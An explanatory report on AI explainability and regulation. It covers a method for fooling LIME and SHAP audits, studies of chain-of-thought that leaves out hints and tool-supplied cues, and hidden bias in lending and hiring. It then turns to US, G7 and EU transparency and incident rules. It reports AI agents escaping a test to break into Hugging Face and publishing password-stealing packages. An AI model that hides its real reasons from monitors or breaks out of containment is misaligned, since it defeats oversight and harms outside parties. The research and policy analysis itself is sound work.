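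In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested how a dishonest company could deceive both methods. They built two models that decided purely by race, using data on 6,172 Florida defendants and 1,994 American communities, and a third that decided purely by sex, using data on 1,000 German credit applicants. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike any real person, so a second piece of software could learn to spot them. Real people got the discriminatory decision, while the artificial copies went to a harmless model that relied on something else.

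LIME wrongly ranked the harmless input first for every test case in the defendant and community data, and for 91% of the German applicants. SHAP gave the wrong main reason for 84% of defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of German applicants. SHAP did slightly better when the harmless model used two inputs, but it still failed to rank the sensitive input first in 67% of defendant cases and 71% of community cases. Disguising a model from SHAP had a drawback for anyone trying to cheat, because the disguised models agreed with the original discriminatory ones on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

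Even an honest lender can get the wrong reason for a model's decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had seen explanation methods contradict one another in their daily work. When that happens, a company has to choose an explanation, and it could choose the one least likely to cause trouble.

### What language models write about themselves

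A language model can produce a plain-English explanation of its output. Reasoning models also write out a chain of thought, which is the working that comes before the answer. Both may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

A model computes each token with its parameters, and much of that computation does not appear in the text it writes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler tokens in place of written working. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy still rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another, so the model had used the extra tokens for useful computation that nobody could read. Training can widen the gap between what a model computes and what it writes, because rewarding correct answers does not by itself reward accurate accounts of how the model reached them. An explanation that a user asks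 for afterwards is also generated text, so it may not describe the computation accurately either.

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint must have made the difference, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them.

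Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models.

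Young then repeated the experiment in 41,832 runs on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A rejected applicant, who will probably see only the final answer, is therefore less likely to learn what influenced it.

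These figures cannot show whether models became much more honest between 2025 and 2026, because measured faithfulness depends on the judge. In Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automated judges rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the same 10,276 cases faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the twelve models under one judge and seventh under another. The judges disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's opinion, where the main question was whether the reasoning only has to mention the hint or must treat it as a reason. Credit law requires the principal reasons for a decision, so the stricter standard seems right for a regulator.

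Some researchers think the test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead judged explanations by whether they helped a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and they carried information that an outside observer couldn't have supplied.

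That is evidence that these explanations are informative. But an explanation can predict nearly all of a model's decisions and still omit the factor that matters most under the law.

### Loans, jobs and unmentioned reasons

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for factors that influenced their decisions on loans, job interviews and university places but were usually missing from their stated reasoning. The software used in the study listed factors that might matter, wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of them, and counted how often the decision flipped. It flagged a factor if the flips went significantly more one way than the other and the reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30% of them.

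Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about religion. It rejected one because of the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other after reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In hiring, the unmentioned effects of gender and race were mostly 3 to 5 points, usually in favour of women and Black applicants. For many other combinations of model and factor, however, the researchers dropped the factor because the reasoning did cite it.

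The reasons a model gives for a decision can be skewed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models assess real mortgage applications and compared files with the same financial profile from mostly white and mostly minority neighbourhoods. The models denied the files from minority neighbourhoods more often and gave more denial codes, or stated reasons, for them. An applicant given four reasons instead of two has more to fix before reapplying, even if each reason is true. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help.

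Companies increasingly let models fetch documents for themselves, which seems to make the models' recorded reasoning less complete. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models by giving them clues about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and checking whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The clue appeared either in the user's message or, in the same words, through a tool, as if the model had looked up an email. Every model recorded the decision less often when the clue came through the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when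 a summary stated it outright. A recruitment system that reads CVs, emails and web pages gets most of its information through tools and as raw material, the conditions in which the recorded reasoning was least complete.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output without relying on the model's own account. They record the numbers a network computes as it reads many inputs, look for a pattern that tracks a concept such as disability, and may strengthen or remove that pattern to see whether the output changes. If it does, they have causal evidence rather than just a plausible explanation.

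*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) traced models' hiring behaviour to their training and internal representations, which to the researchers' knowledge nobody had done before. Across 29 models, it found that being female or Black raised a candidate's chances and being disabled lowered them. It attributed this pattern to alignment, the later training meant to make a model behave well. Alignment had shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and those of gender and race towards higher odds.

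A regulator could use a result like this to ask a developer what happened at a particular stage of training, which is a much more specific question than whether the model is fair. The result would not explain to a disabled applicant why one employer rejected her, because it concerns average tendencies, and an internal pattern linked to disability may have had little effect on her case. An employer that uses a model through a developer's online service also cannot inspect the model's internal numbers, so either the developer must do the analysis or the regulator must obtain the model. Researchers' interpretations of those numbers also need tests as strict as the ones that exposed the flaws in saliency maps.

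### Readable models, rough explanations or more testing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks trying to explain opaque models is a mistake. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can read directly. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and the people affected can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

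Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in neat columns with meaningful headings. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. The simpler model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Complexity also causes mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

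Rudin suggested two possible rules. The stronger would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs as well. The weaker would make companies that introduce opaque models report how accurate a readable alternative would be. The weaker rule seems well worth its small burden in credit decisions, where the data already come in columns, because it would show whether the opaque model is any more accurate. Readable rules can still be unfair. The three-rule model, for example, treats young men and young women differently, though anyone who reads it can see that and object.

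She has much less evidence for decisions based on free text. No one has a three-rule model that can assess a reference letter. An employer could compromise by having a language model extract facts such as years of experience from a CV and using a scorecard to make the decision. The applicant would get exact reasons and could correct any fact the model got wrong, but the employer would lose any other information the model could have drawn from the CV.

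Some researchers accept imperfect explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as signals to use alongside other checks, and proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. However, two methods that agree can both be wrong. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help an engineer find bugs, but it is harder to accept in a letter refusing someone a mortgage.

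The remaining option is to rely less on explanations and more on testing models and documenting the results. Wachter and colleagues advocated counterfactuals but thought large-scale statistics were probably the best way to find systematic bias. The religion effect in loan decisions supports this view, because nobody could have spotted a 3.7-point difference by reading individual letters, each of which gave a respectable reason. However, a statistic about 2,500 applications gives a rejected person nothing specific to contest, and a test can miss a factor that nobody thought to vary.

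For language models, the most promising approach may be to run that kind of test on the person's own file. The landlord could change only the thirty-fourth applicant's income and ask for the ranking again, several times because the output varies. He could then do the same with her rental history, and with both together. If she stays near thirty-fourth throughout, the chatbot's explanation was probably wrong.

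## Voluntary commitments and the reporting order of 2023

A landlord can rerun a chatbot on an applicant's file, but he has to rely on the developer to learn how the model was made or tested. In early 2023, American law let developers decide almost freely how much to tell him. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it published an account of the model's risks but kept secret the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Governments first asked such companies for voluntary commitments.

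### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish a report on every significant new public release. Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may hold back findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

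The reporting commitment covers less than it seems to. The July text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, the commitment covers nearly every major model since. If the frontier moves, a company doesn't have to report on a new model that is only the second most powerful in the world. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set a different threshold for the September signatories, based on each company's own most advanced model. This threshold brings in developers of less powerful models but leaves out a company's smaller and cheaper models, which may have far more users.

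Neither text sets a deadline for the reports, appoints anyone to check them or provides a penalty. The AP noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the companies accepted some outside oversight, without any detail on who would audit them. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public, so a company that clearly broke a promise might face legal consequences, but the loose wording would make a case hard to prove. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Washington security think tank, also called them a valuable first step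 that had to lead to binding regulations.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7 governments published a similar code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, on 30 October 2023. It also calls for a public transparency report on each significant release. Under this code, the reports should also cover risks to human rights, and they should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a model's output. This last provision comes closer to calling for explanations than any of the other promises, though it too concerns the model in general.

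Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire about the code from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which publishes the answers. They do not sign the code itself. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 submissions. The questionnaire had 39 questions and no fixed format, and the submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one took a more model-specific approach. This variation makes it difficult for outsiders to compare organisations, which was one of the aims.

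In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of its reporting framework, with different questions for companies that build models, those that build applications and those that only use AI. By 30 November the OECD had listed 60 reports, 35 of them from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed in both years. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI were not on the list, although Mistral had pledged in May to report. The OECD does not check the reports, and developers face no penalty for not filing.

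### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day that the G7 published its code. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 applied to private companies. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

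Section 4.2 of the order directed the Commerce Department to require information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The company had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of its adversarial tests, including any on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and describe what it had done to make the model safer. These reports went to the government, not the public, and the order gave the department no power to block a release.

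Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that, so the order targeted the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. These models are much smaller than chatbots, but someone might use one to design a pathogen or a toxin. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, used about 10^24 operations according to its developer, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

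Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs might achieve 40% of that speed, which would extend the time to about a month. The government could therefore learn who was able to train a covered model before anyone had done so.

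The Commerce Department started demanding reports in January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule to require them every quarter. Companies would have to disclose any covered training run or computing cluster they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000, a trivial sum for these companies, or up to a year in prison.

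Opponents said Biden was stretching the Act, which Congress had written to help the government get the goods it needed for defence, not to let it supervise the testing of commercial software. The order's defenders could point to Title VII, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production*, lets the government obtain information from private industry through assessments of the country's industrial base. This seems to support a survey of who is training large models and how well they protect them, but it is a weaker basis for quarterly reports that would continue indefinitely and include the results of safety tests.

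No court had settled the question when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The proposed rule never became final, and the only federal reporting duty with legal force had lasted less than fifteen months. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments, which were meant to be temporary.

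### Sixteen companies in Seoul

Around the time of Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

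The next summit, in Seoul, produced a more detailed document, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed it on 21 May, and the UK government added more names in February 2025. The original signatories included all seven companies that had made the first White House commitments, as well as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung, China's Zhipu.ai and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

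 Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff two months earlier, so its promise about future frontier models cost it little.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep below them. If the company could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. In paragraph VII the companies promise to be publicly transparent about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

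A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy paragraph VIII by disclosing that fact. The signatories also agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", which leaves open what they should tell anyone at that stage. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this question. The signatories' approaches could "evolve", provided they published the changes and the reasons.

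The pledge again carried no penalty. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but told Tech Monitor that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 signatories on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%.

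Companies scored best on watermarking and related ways of tracing AI-made content, at 92%, partly because those that made no images or audio got the points automatically. They scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its tables. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the tables. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

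Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, but scores varied widely between items. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a model's abilities, so the high score on that item is weak evidence that the commitment influenced their behavior.

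A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because only the sixth commitment promised publication. A company might, for example, protect its model weights well and sensibly keep the details private. The scores on public reporting are therefore the fairest test. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour, since some companies may have planned to do these things anyway.

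The Seoul promise is easier to judge because it specified a document and a date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline it used. The group found that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed at least part of their commitments. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group considered the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had published a framework. The grades reflect one organisation's judgement of both quality and compliance.

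Still, the deadline probably helped get more of these frameworks published. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the Seoul summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, included ten of the sixteen companies by March 2025, counting xAI's draft.

In July 2026 an expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel accused them of "moving the goalposts". The Seoul text allows such changes as long as companies explain why they made them.

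### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no safety report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the product was ready. TIME reported that Google had made the model available days earlier to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

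Fortune (2025) argued on 9 April that the missing report broke Google's promises at the White House and in Seoul. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google would not tell the magazine whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had examined the model. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking and mentioned outside testers without naming any.

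On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories, who now number 63, include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

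Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its release.

Google has a reasonable defence on timing, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing a report. Calling the model "experimental" is a poor excuse when anyone can use it for free. Google's position on outside testers is weaker still. Under paragraph VIII, companies should explain how outsiders take part, but for five months Google did not do so in its published documents, even after journalists had asked.

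Other companies also delayed safety reports or did not publish them that year. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). When the letter came out in August, xAI had published nothing on the safety of Grok 4, released in July. PauseAI UK said it had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

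### Flexible or unenforceable?

One argument for voluntary rules is speed. Companies can try different methods while the science is unsettled and revise them without waiting for a legislature. They can also share information more candidly when they are less worried about fines. Voluntary commitments are also easy to extend across borders. No statute binds American, Chinese, French, Korean and Emirati developers to the same terms, but developers from all five countries signed the Seoul commitments.

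Critics answer that companies get the credit when they sign and lose little if they later fall short. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". Wang and colleagues do not reject such commitments outright, but want them to be specific, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. The record supports at least their call for specific commitments, since companies did best where the promise was concrete or required no sacrifice, and worst where it was vague or where disclosure could embarrass them.

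Legislators later turned several of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report no later than a frontier model's release, which settles the dispute over timing. Its requirements for safety frameworks and disclosures about outside evaluators correspond to the Seoul terms, and large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights. The law's 10^26 threshold comes from Biden's order. The risk summaries that large developers send to California's emergency office are a rough successor to the quarterly reports in the abandoned Commerce rule. Federal policy moved back toward voluntary measures, including a June 2026 order on testing frontier models.

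Developers can still make a version of Google's "experimental" argument under California's SB 53, which does not count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That would be hard to claim for a free product with hundreds of millions of users. The law also omits the most demanding promise made in Seoul, to stop developing a model whose risks the company cannot control. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, so the state can enforce that promise only if a company chooses to include it in its framework.

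## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024. The Commission had proposed it in 2021 as a law on AI systems with a particular purpose, such as marking exams. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 (LawAI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). Some of the older provisions fit these models badly.

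The added rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Act calls these developers "providers". Providers based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it.

### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models is a rule of thumb, and it also covers models that generate speech, images or video. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, however much computing power it took to train, because it can't do a wide range of tasks.

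The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may arrive before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

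The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It considers the model's size, training data, abilities and reach, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer can ask for a review of the designation after six months. This power could cover some distilled models that the compute threshold misses.

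A company that modifies someone else's model usually remains a customer, but under the guidelines it becomes a developer if the modification takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the limit is 10^25. A bank that uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune that model on its own documents reaches only a thousandth of the limit. If the bank cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes under Article 53. The rule spares small firms, but it also misses some important changes that take very little computing power, such as removing a model's safeguards.

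### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 gives developers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must give the information listed in Annex XII to companies that build on the model. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

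Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but still need a copyright policy and a data summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or sets special terms for services with many users. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so it seems not to qualify. Models with systemic risk are never exempt.

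Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The article doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days count as undue delay.

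Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with contributions from more than a thousand companies, academics and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers that sign it, while its safety and security chapter applies only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk.

### The documentation form

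Signatories record their Article 53 documentation on a standard form, which marks who is supposed to see each item.

| Part of the form | For companies building on the model | For the AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, model name, release dates, any earlier models it builds on | The same |
| Properties | Architecture, types of input and output, maximum input size, parameter count as a range | Parameter count to two significant figures, main design choices and the reasons for them |
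| Distribution and use | Sales channels, licence, acceptable-use policy, intended uses, necessary hardware and software | Sales channels, licence, acceptable-use policy, intended uses |
| Training process | None | Main steps and techniques, key decisions and the reasons for them |
| Data | Types, broad origins, how the developer cleaned and prepared it | Also how the developer obtained and chose it, its quantity, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias |
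| Computing power | None | Total operations, training time, how the developer measured them |
| Energy | None | Energy used in training, computing power needed to run the model on a benchmark |

Signatories do not have to publish any of the form, but they agree to consider publishing parts of it. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories publish contact details for requests and must respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on their models. They also update the form when the model changes and keep every old version for ten years after the model goes on the market.

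The maker of a recruitment tool can therefore learn what kinds of data went into the model and roughly how large it is. It can also ask for any further information it needs to understand the model's limits or meet its own legal duties. But it can't learn from the form how the developer trained the model, which is where an unwanted hiring preference might have arisen. A national regulator that wants the form has to ask through the AI Office, which must state its legal basis and request only what it needs.

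In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls when they collect text from the web, and to obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid. They also agree to take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and to give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

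The safety chapter turns the main Seoul promise into a detailed procedure. Each signatory writes a safety framework that must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In the framework, the company defines risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and states which tiers it will accept. It also sets trigger points during development, such as a given amount of training or a wider group of users, at which it runs a lighter round of tests.

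The signatory must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and review it at least once a year. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework. If a model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until further safeguards reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The signatory decides what level is acceptable, but it has to justify its choice to the AI Office.

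That justification goes into a model report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the market. The company describes the model and how it is supposed to behave, explains why its risks are acceptable, and says what would change that conclusion. It also includes its test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection keeps the company from showing only the model's best behaviour. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months.

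Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and publicly for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought. The Seoul commitments did not require any outside testing.

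The public gets much less information, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercial secrets.

### How quickly incidents must be reported

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

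| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report can be brief. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

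The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only three of the table's four rows, leaving out the second. It was written before legislators added models to the law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI, a legal research group, analyses whether the Act required OpenAI to report this. Nobody died and the platform is not critical infrastructure, so the most plausible category is serious harm to property. But property in EU law seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so on a literal reading the Act required no report.

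The Commission's guidelines close this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. They give the example of a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment, which suggests that a model can cause a breach as well as be the target of one. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, but LawAI argues that a court should also count these breaches as serious incidents, because the reporting duty exists to tell regulators about dangers they would otherwise miss.

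A second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the model most responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way but before the agents had compromised Hugging Face. An incident need only result "directly or indirectly" from a covered model, so Sol's involvement is probably the strongest basis for a duty to report.

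OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. If a future incident involves only unreleased models, a developer will have a credible legal argument for not reporting it.

### Who signed the Code

By early August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the European Commission (2026), the signatories include "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models.

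Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported the work on safety, but called the copyright rules an overreach and thought other parts would hurt innovation. Meta must therefore show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and xAI must do the same for the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

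### A year without fines

Developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish them. Models on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office spent that first year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, receiving information from developers and pressing them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. It still describes these talks as its "first tool of choice".

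In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments adopted in July 2026, gave many of them some of the delay they wanted. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and moved those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also gave makers of older systems four extra months to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the enforcement of Articles 53 and 55.

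Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four powers over model developers, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists by article. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it test a model, or have others test it, and require the access needed to do so. Article 93 lets it order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission usually talks with the developer before issuing such an order, and it can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

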